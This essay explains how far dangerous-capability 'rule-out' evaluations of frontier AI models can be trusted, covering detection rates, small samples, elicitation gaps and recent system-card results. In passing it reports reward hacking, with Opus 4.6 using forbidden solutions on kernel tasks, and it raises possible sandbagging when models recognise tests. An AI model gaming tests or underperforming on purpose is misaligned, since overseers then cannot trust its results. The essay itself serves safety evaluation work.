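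Opus 4.6's score is more than four times that of the biologists, but the comparison is rough because they answered only some of the questions in a preliminary study. It is also unclear what a better comparison would prove. Getting 14% of the questions right presumably didn't mean the biologists could design a novel weapon, and nobody knows whether a person who got 60% right could.

The percentage gives more information than a pass. A developer can be fairly confident that Opus 4.6 is further along the scale from the earlier example than Sonnet 4.5, but doesn't know whether 60% corresponds to a capability of 0.5, 1.5 or 3 on that scale. The improvement of eight percentage points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could be a large step towards the danger, a small one, or just better recall of the scientific literature. Anthropic ran an uplift trial on creative biology with 20 molecular biologists and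 found no statistically significant difference between the help the two models gave, although such a small trial could easily miss a real difference.

A developer can interpret a score like this by comparing it with the score of an earlier model that seemed safe. Anthropic uses the test this way, as a weak signal of whether models are getting substantially better. But it warns that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. It therefore doesn't treat the test as strong evidence for ruling out its more severe weapons threshold.

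Suppose a developer's first model to pass the test in the example has a capability of 0.1, and each new model gains 0.3. The sixth will have a capability of 1.6, past the point where the danger begins. All six pass, and each is only slightly more capable than the one before. If the developer approves each model because it resembles its predecessor, no single step will look like a reason to stop. To avoid this, the developer needs a fixed point on the scale whose danger is known from other evidence.

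Anthropic put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it described in April 2026. According to *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial online summary of that card, Anthropic left out the creative-biology test because expert red-teaming had replaced it.

### Tests as lower bounds

A pass at 0 means the model's capability is at least 0, so the test sets a lower bound. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical theory of dangerous-capability testing around this idea. They ask how far the bound is likely to be below the model's true capability, and how late developers will notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

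The theory places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the severity of the danger they can detect. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where testing is better. A test never detects a danger that the model doesn't have. The model's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects.

If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the probability that the estimate is more than *d* units too low is:

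- probability of missing by more than *d* = e^(−*kd*)

The chance that the estimate is more than one unit too low is 14% with a rate of 2 and 61% with a rate of 0.5. The average shortfall soon settles at about 1 ÷ *k*, where *k* is the rate, so developers with weak tests will consistently underestimate their models even when every positive result is correct.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold at 5, and AI systems whose danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare good testing with weak testing, which has a quarter of the detection rate. When testing detects that a system has crossed the threshold, good testing takes an average of half a time step to do so and weak testing takes one and a half. Weak testing never detects the crossing in just under 10% of cases.

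They then suppose that evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6. Weak testing now misses the crossing 40% of the time, while good testing misses it about 10% of the time because it can still detect the crossing between levels 5 and 6. If the danger threshold is in the poorly tested region, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, because even many good tests below the threshold can't make up for a lack of tests above it.

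The opposite mistake is to put all the tests above the danger threshold. Developers would then see little sign of danger as models approached the threshold, so they might cut back on testing or speed up development. When the tests did detect something, there might be too little time to prepare safeguards. But testing only for dangers just beyond current models is also a problem, because developers decide where to put the next tests using estimates that are already too low, and the errors accumulate.

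Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed testing budget at each step between tests for dangers near the level of the most capable current models and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, because a developer who does must spend more in less time and knows less about how quickly the danger is growing.

The earlier example shows why tests at several levels help. Suppose the developer adds a second error-free test at 1. If the model in the first row of the table passes both tests, the probability that it is dangerous is 42%, compared with 13% when the test at 0 is the only one. If it passes at 0 but fails at 1, it is below the danger level. For the later model in the third row, passing the new test raises the probability from 69% to 82%, whereas passing the old one barely changed it. Bova and colleagues build the same point into their theory. They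 assume that later models will pass every test that earlier models passed, so only tests above the old level of ability can provide new information.

Outsiders have pressed Anthropic to make more of these harder tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, called on the company to work with third parties on new tests for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for that threshold was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic had introduced with an earlier model on 28 May 2026.

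Bova and colleagues did not apply their theory to real evaluations, because the detection rates of existing tests are difficult to work out. A rule-out would need an upper bound on what a model can do, but they left that part of the theory for future work. They also acknowledged that false alarms are plausible in practice.

The assumption of no false alarms is a serious problem for rule-out evaluations. It holds only if developers place each test at the capability needed to pass it, which may be much lower than the severity of its subject. In the example, bioweapons are at 1.5 on the scale, but a model may need a capability of only 0 to pass an exam about them. If the developer places the exam at 1.5, every model that passes will seem dangerous. If the developer places it at 0, the lower bound is correct, but it is 1.5 units below the level the developer is worried about.

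## How far can a low score be trusted?

The worked example assumed that 98% of dangerous models would pass the test, and how reassuring a fail is depends on that figure. A dangerous model could fail because of bad luck, because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because the harm doesn't require the skill they tested.

### Bad luck and too few attempts

Anthropic ran each of its automated autonomy evaluations 30 times on Opus 4.6. If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 30 attempts about one time in five.

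Statisticians express this as a 95% upper bound, which is the success rate at which a run with no successes would happen only 5% of the time. For *n* independent attempts with no successes:

- 95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Thirty attempts give an upper bound of about 9.5%. Kaur calculates that lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. When the number of attempts, *n*, is large, the bound is very close to 3/*n*.

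Whether 9.5% is low enough depends on the capability threshold. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the threshold was attack code that works 10% of the time, so 29 attempts without a success would be enough. But an attacker who can retry many times may not need a 10% success rate. A model with a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts, but a 74% chance of failing every attempt in a 30-attempt test. Retries matter more for hacking, where a failed attempt may cost a few dollars, than for laboratory work, where one could take weeks.

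*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. With a threshold of 10% and 100 attempts, for example, the tester could conclude that the rate is below 10%, with a 5% risk of error, only if the model succeeded four times or fewer.

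A test like this can easily be too small, or what statisticians call underpowered. If the model's true success rate is 5%, half the threshold, a test of 100 attempts has only a 44% chance of establishing that the rate is below 10%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The models may well have been harmless, but the evaluations were too small to establish this reliably.

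Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a procedure based on the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops once it is high or low enough. If the tester wants to tell a 10% success rate from a 1% rate, each success multiplies the ratio by 10 and each failure multiplies it by 0.91. After 32 failures in a row, the ratio is below 1 in 20. When the capability is absent, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a test with a fixed number of attempts and the same guarantees.

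Testing more capabilities requires more attempts at each one. A developer who tests ten, each with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model, has up to a 50% chance of at least one such mistake. The Bonferroni correction, which the paper adapts to this problem, divides the 5% by ten. To bound the model's success rate at 1%, the developer then needs 528 attempts without a success on each capability, up from 299.

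*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that the same correction can hide real risks in uplift trials. An uplift trial normally assumes that a model gives no help until the data show otherwise, so a stricter standard of evidence makes harm harder to find. The paper calls for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and for equivalence tests, which have to show that any effect lies within limits chosen in advance. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" doesn't meet these requirements.

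The formula for the upper bound assumes that attempts are independent. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them is likely to fail on the others. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A set of 520 would then be equivalent to about 150 independent prompts.

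Developers don't always publish enough detail for readers to do these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines some zero and near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, so it can't be used to bound the success rate on other tasks. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed Gemini between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. If a developer reports 0% without the number of attempts, the model may still have succeeded at least once, since one success in 250 also rounds to 0%.

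### Getting the model to do its best

Repeating a test 1,000 times doesn't make a low score trustworthy if the testers use the wrong tools every time. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation inside an AI system. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speed-up would take a human expert about one hour, a 200-fold speed-up about 8 hours, and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours.

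Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. The change of scaffold took the result from just under the 8-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign of "capability overhang", meaning that the available tools kept the model from using some of its ability. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic found Opus 4.6 using forbidden solutions in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation.

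The new scaffold didn't change the outcome of this test, because the threshold was only 100-fold and the model's mean score was above that too. But if the threshold had been 300-fold, Opus 4.6 would have failed with the standard scaffold and passed with the experimental one.

An earlier model's fail therefore applies only to the tools the testers used. A model that reached 150-fold with the standard scaffold would have failed a test with a 300-fold threshold, and the developer might have released it. If the experimental scaffold then raised its score by the same factor as Opus 4.6's, it would reach about 337-fold. An older model might not gain that much, but the developer would have to retest it to find out. A pass remains valid when tools improve, because the model has already reached the threshold.

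In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. One example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites similar work by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR found that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

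Testers also limit the computing a model can use on each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of these caps with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher cap cost around $10, which many attackers could afford.

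AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Models run out of tokens first on long tasks, so a low cap hides the abilities that are likely to matter most for serious attacks. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a cap that was high enough for one model may be too low for its successor.

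Raising the token cap doesn't improve scores on every test. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual cap. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A token cap is therefore less likely to explain a low score on a biology quiz than a low score on a hacking task. AISI is working on a minimum token budget for each test, which it would set by checking that raising the cap further no longer lets the model reach harder tasks.

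Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task is one of the strongest forms of elicitation, and Clymer and colleagues' inability argument depends on it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. A developer who skips this step doesn't know how its model would perform if an attacker trained it for the task.

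### Another route to the harm

Even with perfect elicitation, a low score can be misleading if the evaluation tests the wrong skill. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, the evaluation tested whether a model could write code that moves between machines inside a network. Someone who already had access to the machine controlling the equipment wouldn't need that code, so a model could fail the test and still help that person cause damage.

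Running more attempts doesn't solve this problem either. Kaur points out that a test with no harmful results sets no upper limit on harm in real use unless the developer can justify an assumption linking the test to real use. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. A developer would still have to show that the dangerous task belongs to that family.

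*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Three of these assumptions concern the model being tested.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | Why it is harder to defend for AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm | Nobody tests the ability that matters | The model may notice routes that people miss |
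| A model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous task | The model fails the test but causes harm another way | The model may not need the skills that a person would |
| The testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | The model can do more than its score suggests | The testers have to find the model's true limit, because doing better than human attackers is not enough |

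Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend all three assumptions when the concern is misuse by people. To do so, they would need testers who are better than attackers at finding ways to cause harm and at getting the model to help. Testers can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model and using versions without safety training, which attackers normally can't do. The advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download. It is also smaller against a government with its own experts and a large budget.

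When an AI system acts on its own, there may be no human attacker to compare it with. It could use abilities that the testers never discovered, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for testers to show that they have found them all. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

A developer who keeps training a model after it fails the test has to make further assumptions. The tested ability has to appear before the dangerous one, and early enough for the next round of tests to detect it. The safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on such a gap. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict the size of the gap or be sure it exists. Both abilities could depend on the same underlying improvement and appear together. The developer also has to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and training methods,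 and forecast the effects accurately.

Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review developers' justifications, and propose that regulators could stop development if the justifications are inadequate. This rule would be demanding, because they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. They support running evaluations in the meantime, but not using them to argue that a model is safe.

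### How much can careful testing restore?

A developer could accept all of these problems and still defend a low score. The test might be far easier than causing the real harm, and the testers might have tried several elicitation methods and used a "helpful-only" model, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did much of this with Opus 4.6 and found that versions from different stages of training were strongest in different areas.

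Testing a helpful-only model is a good way to keep refusals from making a capable model look incapable. But it doesn't give the model better tools or more compute, or make a proxy task more relevant.

A wider margin between the rule-out threshold and the danger level protects against a larger elicitation gap, which is how much less capable a model appears in testing than it would be in an attacker's hands. In the earlier example, the threshold was at 0 and the danger began at 1.5. If the elicitation gap is one unit, a model at the danger level will score 0.5 and still pass. If the gap is two units, the model will score −0.5 and fail, and the test will wrongly rule out danger. The margin has to be larger than the gap, and developers rarely know the size of either.

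AISI's results suggest how wide a margin might need to be. For hacking, raising the token cap alone increased the length of task that models could handle about sevenfold. A model that can only manage two-hour tasks under the lower cap may therefore be capable of 14-hour tasks. The same result would be much better evidence that the model couldn't carry out an attack that takes 200 hours of skilled work. A score just below the threshold provides hardly any assurance. On one set of hard programming problems, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 when the threshold was 22.5, and a slightly better scaffold could easily close that gap.

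Using several elicitation methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three methods would miss 20% of dangerous models. If the misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of them. But if half of each method's misses happened because the model could cause harm without the tested skill, no elicitation method would catch those models, and the three together would still miss just over 10%.

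If the evaluation in the earlier example missed 10% of dangerous models instead of 2%, a model that failed would have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, up from 0.4%. A fail would still divide the odds of danger by five, while a pass would multiply them by only 1.8. A low score can therefore change the odds more than a high one even when sensitivity is well below 98%. But a 2.2% chance of danger may be too high to justify releasing the model.

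Developers could learn more about their miss rates by running what Kaur calls a positive control. They would take a reference model known to have the capability and measure how often their elicitation method brings it out. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

A single reference model can show that a method is bad, but it can't establish a test's sensitivity across all dangerous models. By the same formula that gives 299 attempts for a 1% bound, a developer would need 149 independent dangerous models, with the test flagging every one, to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 98%. Nobody has that many, so a claim of 98% sensitivity would have to rest mainly on an argument that the test is very easy for any dangerous model.

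*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would let outsiders check such an argument. Developers would describe the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. They would also justify the rule-out threshold and disclose whether they chose it before the test. In one of the standard's sample reports, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, because novices with an undergraduate science background score 60% and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. The sample report also states that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers would probably not use.

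*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is as sceptical as the 2025 edition about whether current tests can rule out a capability. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart go further, writing that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a capability is absent.

A low score can be good evidence against some kinds of misuse. If a helpful-only model does worse than novices on an easy and relevant test, even after fine-tuning and several other kinds of elicitation, an amateur is unlikely to get expert help from it. The evidence is much weaker if the model narrowly fails a long hacking task with one scaffold and a low token cap. It is weakest for an AI system acting on its own, because the developer can't use the limits of human attackers to judge how much elicitation is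 enough.

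## Which rule-out tests have frontier models passed?

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower weapons threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. The tests behind this decision included long virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions about bioweapons, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology. In another test, the model had to design DNA that would get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

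Six months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed neither of the higher thresholds, which were substantial help to state weapons programmes and full automation of the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or exceeding high levels of ability on the rule-out tests.

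A model can also lose marks by being better than a test's designers expected, as happened in a customer-service test from the same release. The test expected models to refuse to change a basic economy booking, because the airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) highlights Anthropic's account of how Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed. Anthropic left the airline questions out of its results for Opus 4.6 because the test's makers had not yet dealt with the loopholes. This test didn't measure dangerous capabilities, but a rule-out evaluation with the same flaw could give a capable model a reassuringly low score.

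### Opus 4.6's scores

The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gives scores and thresholds for most of the automated tests. In the table, "basic weapons" and "state weapons" are the two weapons thresholds. "Research automation" is the threshold for replacing entry-level researchers, and "research checkpoint" is a lower threshold, for doing a wide range of software tasks that would take a person 2–8 hours.

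| Capability | Test | Opus 4.6's score | Rule-out threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weapons | Two long virology tasks | 0.79 and 0.90 | 0.50 | Pass |
| Basic weapons | Virology troubleshooting questions | 0.483 | 0.221 (experts' average) | Pass |
| Basic weapons | Evading DNA synthesis screening | No designs that reliably worked and evaded screening | Working designs for all 10 pathogens that evade at least one screening method | Fail |
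| State weapons | Six computational-biology tasks | Above the lower bound on all six | A lower bound for each task | Pass |
| State weapons | BioMysteryBench (general computational biology) | Above the human experts | Human experts' score | Pass |
| Research checkpoint | 45 hard software tasks | 21.24 solved on average | 22.5 | Fail |
| Research automation | Speeding up a kernel | 190-fold with the standard scaffold | 100-fold | Pass |
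| Research automation | Forecasting, medium version (lower is better) | 5.76 | 5.8 | Pass |
| Research automation | Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | Fail |
| Research automation | Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.975 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Research automation | Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34-fold | 4-fold | Pass |
| Research automation | Training a four-legged robot, two versions | 20.96 and 21.99 | 12 | Pass |
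| Research automation | Writing a compiler, basic tests | 98.2% | 90% | Pass |
| Research automation | Writing a compiler, complex tests | 65.8% | 90% | Fail |
| Research automation | Research suite 2 | 0.6124 | 0.6 | Pass |
| Cyberattacks | Cybench | 93% of attempts; every challenge within 30 attempts | None | No threshold to pass |

Some of these passes are much more convincing than others. Anthropic usually reported the best of its 30 attempts at each automated research test, which is cautious when the aim is to rule out a danger, since attackers can retry too. On the medium forecasting task, Opus 4.6 beat the threshold in only one trial, so its average score was presumably below it. On the task of building a scaffold for a weaker model, its average score was well above the threshold, which no earlier Claude model had managed.

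The computational-biology result was also a first, because no earlier Claude model had crossed the lower bound on all six tasks. Anthropic built the tasks with the company Faculty.ai, and outside partners helped to set a lower and an upper bound for each one. They involve analysing and engineering pathogens with specialist software. BioMysteryBench is less directly related to the danger, since it consists of beneficial research tasks. Anthropic includes it because the ability to speed up science generally is relevant to the state weapons threshold.

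Longer tasks seem to have been harder for Opus 4.6 in the research tests. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need 4 hours to reach the threshold on the robot task, 4–8 hours on the language-model task, and 8 hours on the medium forecasting and scaffold-building tasks. Opus 4.6 passed all of these but failed the complex compiler tests, whose threshold corresponds to about 40 hours of work. However, 40 hours wasn't a firm limit, because the model went well past that mark on the kernel task with an experimental scaffold.

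### What did the fails rule out?

Opus 4.6 narrowly failed the hard software tasks. If that result were trustworthy, it would rule out research automation as well as the checkpoint, because a model that can't do most software tasks of 2–8 hours can hardly replace a researcher. Anthropic did not make that argument. It had already met the requirements its policy attaches to the checkpoint, and the same model was passing tests that Anthropic describes as harder, so the fail more likely reflected the limits of the test than those of the model.

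Opus 4.6 failed only one basic-weapons test, the DNA screening test. Every model Anthropic tested could design DNA that either assembled properly or evaded screening, but none could reliably design DNA that did both. Failing this test would rule out the weapons threshold only if attackers always needed a model's help to evade screening, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. It released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

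The complex compiler tests require sustained work, but an entry-level AI researcher may never have to write a compiler for an unusual programming language. Research suite 2 is a better rule-out because its tasks come from training materials and scaled-down projects at Anthropic. Anthropic argues that a model unable to do most of them would not meet expectations for an entry-level researcher, so failing the suite would be strong evidence that the model can't automate research. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both passed it.

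Anthropic checked two ways in which the scores might be too low. It found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late on. Because most of the research tests count the best of 30 attempts, Anthropic doesn't think this or the other faults it found changed the overall assessment. It also looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and of refusing, then gave it two sets of LAB-Bench questions, and its scores did not change significantly. This is some evidence against sandbagging on practical biology, but it doesn't cover the software, forecasting or compiler tests that the model failed.

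### The tests Anthropic dropped

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the state weapons or research automation threshold, but it relied on staff judgement, trials and expert red-teaming rather than automated tests. The automated tests for state weapons were largely saturated, and Anthropic wrote that these and most of the research tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out.

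The card is inconsistent about how much the automated research tests mattered. It calls the first research suite, which contains the kernel, forecasting, robot and compiler tasks, "load-bearing", but elsewhere it says that Anthropic doesn't use automated evaluations to rule out the higher level of autonomy. The summary of that suite also says the model passed everything except forecasting, although the complex compiler score was below its threshold too. Anthropic is discontinuing the suite.

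Anthropic removed some weapons tests before assessing Opus 4.6 because they had saturated during the testing of Opus 4.5 and could not rule a capability in or out. It doesn't name the removed tests, but its list of weapons tests for Opus 4.6 omits the bioweapons questions and LAB-Bench, both of which it had used on Opus 4.

The cyber tests had no threshold, but some were meant to work as rule-outs. Anthropic describes one group of seven challenges, which involve breaking into insecure software on a remote server, as effective rule-outs because a model without these skills is unlikely to run attacks alone or help experts much. Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven. Across the five categories for which Anthropic gives results, it solved 45 of 49 challenges.

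Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber tests and that the company could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress. The claim of saturation fits Cybench better than CyberGym, another hacking test, on which Opus 4.6 scored 66% and a better model could score higher. But Anthropic's staff had also seen the model do things that none of the tests measured, including some they had expected only from later models.

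### Anthropic's later models

By April 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. *Section 2* of the unofficial summary of the model's system card says the model gives "specific, actionable information". Tests could no longer rule out this ability. The model also saturated many of the other concrete tests, so Anthropic relied partly on judgement calls to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low.

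Anthropic cleared some later models by comparing them with earlier ones. On 28 May it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. On 24 July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release, and judged that Opus 5 had not crossed the research automation threshold.

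Comparing a model with another can support a rule-out even when every test is saturated. If a developer has good reason to think that one model lacks a capability, it has good reason to think a weaker model lacks it too. But the second conclusion can't be more certain than the first, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger in the area that matters. Opus 4.5 was generally weaker than Opus 4.6, for example, yet it scored higher on one of the two long virology tasks.

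The comparison also works only for models behind the frontier. Anthropic's card of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, as advancing the frontier in coding and problem-solving and improving on scientific reasoning. A developer can't clear such a model by comparing it to a stronger one, so the developer needs a test that the new model fails or some other evidence.

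### METR's longest tasks

METR's test suite reached its limit in the same period. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

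The May figure is a lower bound. METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks long enough for the model to fail often. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours could get much the same result.

METR doesn't set a rule-out threshold for the suite, but a developer could, for example by deciding that a model with a 40-hour horizon needs stronger safeguards. Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours would have been well below that threshold, even allowing for a large elicitation gap. A model whose horizon is reported as "at least 16 hours" could have a true horizon below 40 hours or far above it. The suite therefore can't rule out a 40-hour horizon for that model, though it still can for weaker ones.

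### OpenAI's models

OpenAI mostly publishes its conclusions as levels, High and Critical, rather than as scores on particular tests. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's category for AI that speeds up AI research.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. By the time it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it had classified it as Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

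Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. Only ExploitGym can still show improvement by later models. OpenAI had already classified the model as Critical, the top level of danger, but a developer who looked only at the 42.4% might have thought it was some way from that level.

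GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November in two versions, Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes findings that both versions met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol did not meet it, so OpenAI's assessment could still rule out that level for Sol.

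OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests for High capability from those for Critical capability. Both models are already High, so the first group can no longer rule that level out. thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical-level ones. The lower scores still don't rule out High capability. He also worries that the model may have recognised the tests and underperformed, since OpenAI saw more signs of this recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. He doubts that the models have reached Critical capability in biology but isn't confident that they haven't.

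Outside testers found no sudden change either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model whose biology results were mixed compared with earlier models. An early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test of evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio could not have measured the model's capabilities with that version, but it also had an unreleased version with no biological safeguards.

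OpenAI still runs some of the older biology tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists a multiple-select virology troubleshooting test, apparently the same type that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 passed by a wide margin. It also lists tasks that sound newer, such as predicting protein function.

Some of the new tests for GPT-6.2 have no agreed threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) relays OpenAI's description of one such test, in which the model had to run a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms that would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for what would be concerning, so no score could count as a pass or a fail.

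OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous ideas from open-ended prompts. Turner reports that they found it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is a kind of low score, and it is evidence against the model being able to give the most worrying form of help with biology. But the experts used minimal prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model.

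### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 with a safety report. In passages quoted by thezvi, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching three of its thresholds. These cover significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, biological information that could lead to severe harm, and the ability to avoid or undermine human oversight, which Google calls stealth and situational awareness.

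Google's wording is weaker than OpenAI's in August. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, while Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching its thresholds. A model could be approaching a threshold and still be safely below it, which is roughly what a first pass should mean if the developer builds in a safety buffer.

Google's framework also covers manipulation and machine-learning research, but neither is among the three thresholds. This suggests Google was more confident about those two categories, but omitting them from the list is not the same as publishing a rule-out. thezvi found many of the report's scores impossible to interpret. He also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Any low scores are therefore harder to rely on.

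### How long did the tests last?

The dates allow rough estimates for some tests. In the table, a finding about an OpenAI level reflects all the evidence the company used, not a single test.

| Test or finding | In use by | First known pass | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's virology troubleshooting questions | May 2025 | November 2025 or earlier | At most about 6 months |
| Anthropic's six computational-biology tasks | May 2025 | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | About 9 months |
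| Anthropic's DNA screening test | May 2025 | None by February 2026 | More than 9 months |
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* tasks | January 2026 | Reached their limit by May 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Just over 3 months |
| OpenAI's finding of no Critical cyber capability | July 2026 (GPT-5.6) | August 2026 (Astra, not ruled out) | About 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's finding of no High AI self-improvement | July 2026 (GPT-5.6) | November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | About 4 months |

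These periods are measured between publication dates, so they could be off by months. A developer may have used a test before it appeared in a system card, and an unreleased model may have passed it before the public knew. Even so, METR's tasks reached their limit in about the time that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed between two rounds of testing. A developer who starts designing a replacement only after a model passes could easily have no working rule-out test when the next model is ready.

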